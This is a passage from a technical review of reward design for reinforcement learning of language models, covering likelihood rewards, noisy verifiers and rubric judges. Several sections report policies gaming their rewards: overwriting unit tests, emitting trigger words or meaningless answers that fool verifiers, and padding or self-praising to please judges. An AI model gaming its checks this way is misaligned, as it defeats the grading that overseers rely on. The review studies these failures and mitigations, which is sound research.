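| Advantage, probability | 0.53 | −0.13 | −0.20 |
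| Advantage, log-probability | 2.25 | −0.14 | −1.06 |
| Advantage, JEPO | 1.10 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Supervised share, probability | 75% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Supervised share, log-probability | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Supervised share, JEPO | 75% | 12.5% | 6.25% |

The log-probability reward penalises the two weakest chains heavily, although they are hardly less useful than the chain at 0.1. JEPO gives most of the credit to the chain that worked. Its supervised term also concentrates on that chain, exactly as VeriFree's does, so the objection about the apples applies fully only to the log-probability of single chains. When every chain is bad, VeriFree's supervised term shrinks with the average probability, but JEPO's keeps its full size, so JEPO still trains the policy to write 6 even if all four chains arrive at 7 apples.

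Tang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On the MATH test problems, JEPO with four chains about matched training with a SymPy-based check, and with the larger model it scored slightly higher, at around 70%. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, describe methods of this kind as consistently worse than training with a verifier. The version of JEPO that scores single chains did worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think this was because the evaluation sampled answers at a temperature of 1.

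The next experiment used about 22,000 problems from NuminaMath, at least 40% of which had answers the SymPy check couldn't handle. JEPO improved more slowly than ordinary training by the SymPy score, but finished slightly ahead when a language model also reviewed the answers that SymPy had rejected. Tang and colleagues then combined the two methods, using the SymPy reward for questions where the check accepted at least one response and JEPO for the rest. The combination did about as well as the better method on each measure, so it is a sensible choice for mixed data.

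JEPO made held-out reference proofs more likely than supervised fine-tuning did, for both model sizes. This contradicts the finding that log-probability methods can only match supervised fine-tuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that Tang and colleagues trained about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Tang and colleagues' models were also larger. But JEPO and supervised fine-tuning were compared after the same number of passes through the data, which favours JEPO because it writes several chains of thought for every proof and so uses much more compute per pass. Both studies measured the likelihood of reference proofs, not the quality of new ones.

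Tang and colleagues also varied the weight of the supervised term, which bears on Zhou and colleagues' suspicion. On MATH, weights between 0 and 0.01 generally worked best. They think a larger weight teaches the policy to memorise the answer regardless of the chain of thought, which is the harm in the apples example. On proofs, a weight of about 1 worked best, and with no supervised term the likelihood levelled off at a worse value. They think this is because a chain of thought for a proof is only an outline, so the policy still has to learn to write the proof itself. Both groups may therefore be right about the supervised term, for answers of different lengths.

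### Rewarding a plan for the next chapter

Book chapters are longer still. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a policy to plan them. The policy reads a summary of the story so far, character descriptions, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one, then reasons and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model scores the real next chapter $y$ with and without the plan $a$. The reward, which they call VR-CLI, depends on the percentage by which the plan reduces the chapter's perplexity:

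$$I = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the information about the story. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 for one between 0.05% and 1%, 0.9 for one between 1% and 2%, and 1 for anything larger. Even a 1% reduction in perplexity makes a 2,000-token chapter about half a billion times as likely. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's plans made the chapters very slightly less likely on average. After training, the improvement ranged from 0.60% for historical fiction to 1.68% for science fiction.

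Two features of this design probably protect the reasoning. An empty plan earns 0 and a harmful plan can't earn less, so the policy gains nothing by writing less. The model that scores the chapter is also frozen, so the policy can't raise its reward by learning the chapters themselves. The log-probability reward in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments had neither feature.

Gurung and Lapata also asked professional writers to compare chapters written from the plans. They estimate that readers would prefer the trained model's chapter to one written without reasoning 76.5% of the time, and to one written with untrained reasoning 64.7% of the time. Each estimate rests on about 20 comparisons, so the 64.7% could easily be due to chance. Supervised fine-tuning did far worse than any other method and produced repetitive text, though it had only 22 books to train on. The reduction in perplexity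 correlated only weakly with readers' preferences, at 0.33. Even so, these preferences are better evidence than a perplexity score that a likelihood reward can improve long writing.

A plan could also earn the reward by making any fictional prose more likely. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) adds a term that lowers the reward when the plan raises the likelihood of a random chapter from another book.

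### Keywords and rankings

A simpler alternative to using the probability of a long reference answer is to check for its keywords. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, note that the VeriFree and RLPR experiments used answers of about ten words. In their method, RLVRR, a language model extracts keywords for each main point of a reference response before training, and the policy is then rewarded for using them in the same order. If the keywords are "evaporation", "condensation" and "rain", a response that mentions evaporation and then rain scores 2/3 on that point, while one that mentions rain and then evaporation scores 1/3. Short programs, also written in advance by a language model, check stylistic features such as length and formatting.

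They trained Qwen2.5 base models on 10,000 open-ended instructions and averaged the scores on five benchmarks of such tasks.

| Training method | Examples | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10,000 | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100,000 | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| RLPR (mean token probability) | 10,000 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Judge with a rubric | 10,000 | 28.3 | 37.2 |
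| RLVRR | 10,000 | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLPR beat supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts by less than a point. This supports Kwiatkowski and colleagues' finding on long answers with a different measure, since these benchmarks score what the model writes rather than the likelihood of a reference answer. RLVRR did best, but it beat supervised fine-tuning on ten times as much data by only about one point. Part of its advantage over RLPR comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format and length, the kind of features RLVRR's style checks reward.

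In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) rank responses by how likely each makes the reference response, and reward them by rank rather than by the likelihood itself, much as NOVER does. They also count the reasoning steps that both contain a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and make the reference more likely. Neither measure depends on how small the probabilities are, so answer length causes no numerical problems. To avoid unstable training from a cold start, they first fine-tuned the models on 20,000 examples with long chains of thought.

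That first stage produced most of the improvement. On WritingBench, Llama 3.1-8B scored 49.6 before training, 71.3 after fine-tuning and 72.1 after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B went from 75.1 to 76.6 and then 78.2. The largest gain from reinforcement learning was on a test of open-ended text generation, where Llama rose from 37.5 to 49.8 and Qwen from 42.0 to 49.8. Language models graded all the writing tests. The results suggest that a likelihood reward can improve a model further after supervised fine-tuning if the model already tends to reason, though the warm start in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments did not lead to such a gain on proofs.

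In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) reward a policy for reaching intermediate results as well as the final answer. A language model extracts these results from a reference solution, and the policy receives part of the reward for each one it reaches. Reaching the final answer earns the full reward, so the policy isn't penalized for taking a shorter route. The method falls between ordinary reinforcement learning, which would reward only the final answer, and using every token as a checkpoint, which would come close to imitating the reference. They report progress on very hard mathematics problems where the policy learned nothing from a reward for the final answer alone.

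### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest building datasets whose answers range from short to long. Mathematics problems with full solutions would suit this well, because the same question could have a number, a two-sentence justification or the whole solution as its reference answer. Answer length would then vary while question difficulty stayed fixed. Researchers could train one model on each version with the log-probability, the mean token probability, JEPO and supervised fine-tuning, using the same compute for every method and training for as long as Tang and colleagues did.

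They would also need to delete the chain of thought and score the reference answers again. If the answers were just as likely without it, the policy would not be using its reasoning, however long the chain. People or a proof checker should also grade the solutions the trained models write, since a model can assign high probability to a reference proof without being able to write a valid proof itself. If JEPO still beat supervised fine-tuning, and lost its lead when the chain was removed, then a log-probability reward can teach reasoning for long answers and the earlier runs were too short. If the chains disappeared at the same answer length however long the models trained, more training would not fix the reward, and a design like VR-CLI's, which gives no reward for writing less, would be more promising for proofs.

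## What training does to a reward that makes mistakes

Every reward described so far makes mistakes, and training applies it hundreds of thousands of times to a policy that changes in response. Developers who prefer exact checks expect the policy to find the weak points of any more flexible grader. Others think a grader only has to reward good answers more often than bad ones. Both sides cite experiments, and much of the disagreement arises because those experiments studied different kinds of mistakes.

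### Random errors mostly slow training down

Suppose a verifier has a false positive rate of $f_+$ and a false negative rate of $f_-$, and nothing else about a response affects its chance of an error. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $r$ be the reward the verifier gives. A wrong answer earns 1 with probability $f_+$ and a correct one with probability $1 - f_-$, so

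$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = f_+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$$

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3, a wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.1 and a correct one gets 0.7. Statisticians call the difference, $J = 0.6$, Youden's index.

If the policy solves a problem with probability $s$, its average reward on that problem is $f_+ + Js$. Subtracting this average as a baseline leaves an expected advantage of $J(1-s)$ for a correct answer and $-Js$ for a wrong one. The false positive rate $f_+$ cancels out, and both advantages are $J$ times what a perfect verifier would give. With RLOO and $J = 0.6$, the policy needs about 1.7 times as many steps to make the same progress. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change. On a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, GRPO's expected advantages in a large group are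 only about 39% of what a perfect verifier would give.

On such a problem, 73% of the rewarded responses would be wrong because wrong responses are so common. Training can still improve the policy because a correct response is seven times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out where this leads over a whole run. They treat GRPO as a kind of natural selection in which types of response with above-average rewards spread. In the simplest case, the total probability $p$ of wrong responses to a problem changes at the rate

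$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong responses die out. At zero the policy only drifts, and below zero wrong responses take over.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped unit test results. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs for each setting.

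| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Problems solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The results agree with the prediction about the sign of $J$. They don't establish the stronger claim that random errors change the speed of learning but not the final accuracy, because training stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still well below the clean one. The theory also doesn't support this claim for runs with a KL penalty, because a weaker reward signal balances the penalty at a lower accuracy, so further training wouldn't close the gap.

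False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. Rad and colleagues connect this with how fast errors die out late in training, but their formulas predict faster late convergence in the run without false negatives, which did worse. The equation above explains the difference better. At the untrained model's accuracy, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so learning should start more than twice as fast in the run with only false negatives.

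Other experiments with random errors mostly agree, with some large exceptions. Gupta and Joshi summarise work by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, against 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Their setup may account for part of the damage, because they used a KL penalty and no clipping, and restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

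### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

All of this assumes that the policy can't influence the errors. Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts any response containing a particular word, and the policy uses that word in 1% of its wrong answers. The false positive rate is 0.01 and $J$ is 0.99, so the verifier looks excellent. But on a hard problem, where most other responses earn nothing, a response containing the word has a large advantage, so training makes the policy use the word more. The false positive rate then climbs towards 1, and $J$ falls towards 0. The policy can also use the same word on every problem, whereas it has to work out each correct answer separately.

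Egashira and colleagues built verifiers with faults of this kind for simple arithmetic tasks in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). According to Gupta and Joshi, training with a verifier that accepted any response containing a particular word reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a different trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a third fault, which rewarded its trigger only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the policy already produced it before training. $J$ doesn't include either quantity, and Egashira and colleagues conclude that neither $J$ nor the overall error rate reliably predicts how training will go. The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers chose the faults by hand and used easy tasks.

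A policy can also learn to avoid false negatives. When the verifier rejected correct answers written in English, the policy began answering in Chinese.

Real verifiers don't always have faults that a policy can exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report on training with the original, incomplete tests for the MBPP programming exercises. The missing tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. False positives did not become more common in any of three model families, and in one they slowly declined. A likely reason is that the gaps differ from exercise to exercise, so no single strategy can exploit them all.

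The danger is greater when the policy can alter the verifier, for instance by overwriting the tests. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues that the survey also covers, a small model came to do this in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Label-free rewards have a similar weakness because the policy's own outputs determine them. Long training runs that use these rewards collapse.

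### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Gupta and Joshi point out that *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner et al., 2026) and *Noisy Data Is Destructive* (Zhu et al., 2026) studied different errors, although their titles seem to contradict each other.

Plesner and colleagues mainly flipped the results of unit tests at random. When they flipped every reward in up to 15% of groups, the best validation score stayed within two points of the clean run. Flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The difference makes sense because reversing every reward in a group has no effect when the rewards are all equal, while flipping a single reward creates a misleading comparison.

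Zhu and colleagues replaced reference answers with wrong answers that a model had given. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A random wrong reference does little harm because the policy almost never gives that answer, so nothing earns a reward and the policy doesn't change. But if the wrong reference is a mistake the policy often makes, training reinforces the mistake and penalises the correct answer. For that question, $J$ is negative even if its average over the dataset is high.

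So the titles are compatible, but "good enough" is riskier to generalise from. When Plesner and colleagues also used real language models as verifiers, the best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier, but the reward levelled off at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested whether a verifier that grades better also trains models better. The earlier figures on how rarely rule-based checkers accept wrong answers come from this study. It also found that these checkers miss more correct answers as models improve. On one difficult dataset, they recognised only about 78% of a strong reasoning model's correct answers.

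They therefore built a hybrid verifier in which, as in TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecks every answer the rules reject. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks after training with the hybrid and 55.0% after training with rules alone. Training with the hybrid took about a quarter longer. The gain was 3.6 points on general science questions, where the rules accepted fewer than half of the correct answers.

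The next step was to fine-tune the small model for grading. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But it did worse when used in training. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's independent grades of the same policy fell, because the policy had learned to give nearly empty answers or meaningless text that the fine-tuned model accepted. Even the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6%, almost no improvement over the rules.

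This happened in the hybrid verifier, where the rules correctly rejected the meaningless answers, but every rejected answer then went to the language model to be graded again. A hybrid therefore recovers correct answers that the rules wrongly reject, but it doesn't protect against exploitation, because an answer has to pass only one of the two graders.

Verifiers can have this weakness even without fine-tuning. When Huang and colleagues tested verifiers directly with worthless answers, the model they had not fine-tuned accepted some kinds more than 20% of the time, and the verifier from *General-Reasoner* accepted one kind 28.5% of the time. No policy had exploited the model they had not fine-tuned in training, but they suspect that their policies were too weak to discover its flaw. A training run without exploitation is therefore only weak evidence that a verifier is safe, especially if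 the next policy will be stronger. Chance also affects whether a run collapses. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed.

One verifier held up, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. It gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, which Huang and colleagues think gives a misleading answer fewer chances to influence it. But it also had twice as many parameters as the verifier that failed and different training data, and it was tested in only one reported run. The result is a good reason to try verifiers that don't write out their reasoning, but it doesn't show why this one held up.

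### Judges that misapply the rubric

A rubric gives the policy many criteria to satisfy, and a judge can be wrong about each one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these mistakes from faults in the rubric itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models then graded the same responses against the same rubrics. Any difference between the training reward and the panel's reward must come from the judges.

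Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The rise is more informative than the level, because a judge that makes random errors will wrongly credit some new criteria even if the policy never exploits it.

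The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria before training, a rate that many developers would consider usable. Gunjal and colleagues used the same judge in their main rubric experiments. In the medical run with this judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising.

Both judges mistakenly gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or mentioned a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

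### Rubrics that leave things out

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward a worse response. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's response to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when grading by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

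The way the rubrics were weighted may explain this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it might mislead. In the earlier medical example, a response could state the right dose and then add three false claims about side effects without losing a point.

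During training, responses got longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they did not train with rebalanced rubrics to test whether that fixed the problem. Under the strong judge, the HealthBench score kept improving to the end of training, but about three-quarters of that benchmark's weight also goes to criteria that reward including something, so the improvement may partly reflect the same tendency to add material.

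### Which biases a policy finds

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) added one known bias at a time. The policy, Qwen3-4B, received an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever its response had a chosen feature: certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise for its own answer. Exploitation began when the total reward diverged from the ordinary score and the feature became common among high-scoring responses.

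The table gives the step at which this happened. The odds ratio is measured over the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in the rest.

| Feature | Training data | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
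| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Blessing | Instructions | – | never |
| Format | Medical | – | never |

Within each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because rewarding those answers also spread the feature. This pattern comes from only six runs with one small model, but it agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that the initial frequency of a trigger matters. A short, clean run is weak evidence that a bias is harmless, since self-praise looked harmless for over 450 steps.

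Exploitation lowered performance on HealthBench, where the policy trained on medical data with the ordinary judge scored 47.4% and the one that had learned to praise itself scored 36.1%. But on Arena-Hard, some exploiting policies scored as well as the others or better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's own judge gives higher scores for some of the same features.

A policy can learn to fool even a judge that reasons before it decides. Gupta and Joshi summarise a comparison of judges with and without reasoning by Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind DeepSeek-GRM). Policies exploited the judges without reasoning at every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges produced responses that also fooled the stronger judge used as the standard of quality, with a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. This casts some doubt on any study in which language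 models supply the standard, including the two rubric studies above, because a policy that learns to please judges in general may also fool a panel of three.

### Correcting the reward, or improving the judge

A developer who knows both error rates can correct for random errors, on average, by replacing each reward $r$ with $(r - f_+)/J$, where $f_+$ is the false positive rate and $J$ is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. The expected reward is then exactly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3, a reward of 1 becomes 1.5 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.17. The correction magnifies noise when $J$ is small. It has no effect if applied before GRPO's normalisation, which cancels any shift or rescaling applied equally to the whole group.

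Gupta and Joshi report that such corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward with real verifiers. One such correction failed on wrong references drawn from a model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Nobody had tested one against errors that a policy can trigger.

Another approach is to train the judge on the exploits that policies have found. In one experiment in the survey, this reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred before. A new search still found answers that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time. Occasional checks by a trusted grader also help, but Egashira and colleagues needed one on every second step to prevent collapse, and the policy kept producing the trigger.

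### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable, and the method requires no extra judging.

In the bicarbonate example, response A recommends a dangerous dose and scores 0.43, while response B recommends the right one and scores 0.57. If dropout removes the dose criterion for a step, A scores 0.65 and B only 0.35, so that update favours the dangerous answer. A and B still average 0.43 and 0.57 over the four ways of leaving out one criterion. Dropout therefore adds noise without changing which response scores higher on average, and the noise is greatest for responses whose reward comes from a single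 criterion.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and scored them every 20 steps with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scores below are the stronger judge's, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Model | Test | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
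| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Without dropout, the largest model's score on ResearchQA fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when dropout removed half the criteria. The score without dropout peaked at 67.5 around step 200, so stopping training then would have given a score at least 10 points higher than every figure in that row.

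Deciding when to stop training requires a measure other than the training reward. A developer can use the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much as the training judge but is needed only at checkpoints. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those responses are under the policy when the rubric is removed. In all four of their runs, this gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

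Some rubrics repeat the same requirement in different words, so removing one criterion leaves a near-copy in place. Removing similar criteria together gave better results in both subjects and at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses did worse than making no change, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on whatever the policy was learning to exploit. Yang and colleagues ran each condition once, so the small differences in the table may be noise.

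Dropout can't add criteria missing from the rubric. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for these gaps before training begins. One language model tries to write a poor response that earns full marks. If a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In their example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the city's name, and the revised one also catches the false location.

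On nine sets of paired responses, the repaired rubrics scored the better response higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Training with the repaired rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. This method addresses omissions in rubrics most directly, but a language model simulates the attacks before training, and a policy may find different ones after several hundred steps.

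### Learning only from trusted failures

Many checks, such as unit tests, are better at detecting failure than at confirming success. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that 64.5% of the programs Qwen3-4B wrote for TACO programming problems that passed the public tests were wrong. On CodeContests the figure was 20.7%.

Their method, NOPO, never directly reinforces an accepted response. It only makes rejected ones less likely. If $c$ of the $G$ responses to a prompt pass the check, the loss is

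$$\frac{c}{G} \cdot \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i\,:\,r_i = 0} \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid p)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

$\beta$ controls how quickly the pressure on a response fades once the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference policy does. The factor $c/G$ is needed because lowering a response's probability doesn't determine which responses replace it. If 4 of 16 responses pass, the other 12 get a quarter of the full weight. If none pass, the policy doesn't change, since there is no sign that it can produce a better alternative.

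The results on CodeContests depend heavily on how many attempts the policy gets. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the last two columns, where NOPO is clearly better. For a single attempt, GRPO is ahead by 10 points, and NOPO barely improves on the untrained model. NOPO is therefore the better choice only for developers who can test many candidate programs.

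The $J$ analysis would predict GRPO's gain at pass@1, since the public tests rejected 91% of the wrong CodeContests programs and no correct ones, giving a $J$ of about 0.91. NOPO also has less to learn from when a check catches few failures. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the policy's own model looked for errors and caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers. NOPO's gain in pass@16 there was about two points or less.

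### What remains untested for likelihood rewards

Likelihood rewards prevent the policy from exploiting the reward by writing an empty or misleading answer, because they score the reference answer instead of the policy's own. The policy can influence the reward only through its chain of thought or by changing the probabilities it assigns to the reference answer.

These routes have already caused failures. Early NOVER runs ended in garbled or almost absent reasoning, and the log-probability reward on proofs kept rising while the chain of thought disappeared. Wrong references should also cause the trouble seen in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, because if the stored answer is a mistake the policy often makes, the chains of thought that lead to it earn the highest rewards.

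A direct test of how these rewards hold up under long training is missing. The likelihood-reward section of Gupta and Joshi's survey reports accuracy and agreement with human graders, but no experiment designed to test whether a policy can exploit the reward. RLPR's agreement with human judgments doesn't rule out exploitation, since Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier also looked good on a fixed set of answers. A suitable experiment would train on a likelihood reward for well over 500 steps, have people or an exact check grade the policy's own answers at regular intervals, and look for the point where the reward rises but the grades do not. Repeating it with a known share of wrong reference answers would show whether a likelihood reward's finer gradations make such errors more or less harmful.

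## Do the gains come from the reward, and do they carry over to other models and subjects?

Higher scores after training don't necessarily show that a new reward works, because some models improve even when the reward is assigned at random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and changed only the reward. The table shows how much each reward raised the model's MATH-500 score from its starting point of 49.4%.

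| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and some of these models got worse. A random reward has a $J$ of 0, and the earlier analysis of random errors predicts only drift at that value. This prediction fits the Llama and OLMo results much better than the Qwen results.

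The gains also depend on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### What changed in Qwen's answers

Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. Asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, filled in the output itself (10.816653826391969, which is correct), and answered $3\sqrt{13}$. Its answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

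Shao and colleagues then made the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they restricted the rewards to answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen, but the incorrect-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. Using code therefore explains only part of the gains.

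Some of the gain may also come from an understated starting score. According to Graphcore's summary of *Spurious Rewards*, critics put the untrained model's score at 64.3%, not 49.4%. From that starting score, random rewards would have added about 6.5 points, correct ones about 14, and the format reward nothing. The *Spurious Rewards* team itself reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt improved the untrained model's score by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its untrained version given a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training.

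### Does clipping favour what the model already does?

None of this explains how a random reward can push a model in any direction. The 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* suggested clipping as the cause but left the exact mechanism to future work, while the 2026 version presents clipping bias as the explanation.

Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. With random rewards, the advantage is as likely to be positive as negative, so the pushes on a token cancel on average. Clipping upsets this balance. Once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, clipping removes further upward pushes but leaves the downward ones, and below $1-\varepsilon$ it does the reverse. For some positive $\mu$, the average push is

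$$\begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping pulls it back from both sides. A token that starts at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can reach 1.02, so any systematic push on this token is upward. Over many steps, the policy would do more of what it was already likely to do, which for Qwen includes writing code.

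If this is right, the gains should disappear without clipping. They did disappear over 650 steps in Shao and colleagues' main comparison, but with other random seeds, the unclipped runs rose or fell by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same model and data and found nearly the opposite. Unclipped runs often improved, and clipped runs sometimes declined.

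Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction, which affected at most 0.2% of tokens. This comparison of absolute sizes does not rule out a large effect from clipping, because the ordinary part averages out to about zero under random rewards, while a small, consistent bias from clipping can add up over hundreds of steps. Their runs without clipping are better evidence that clipping is not the sole cause of the gains.

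### Memorised test questions

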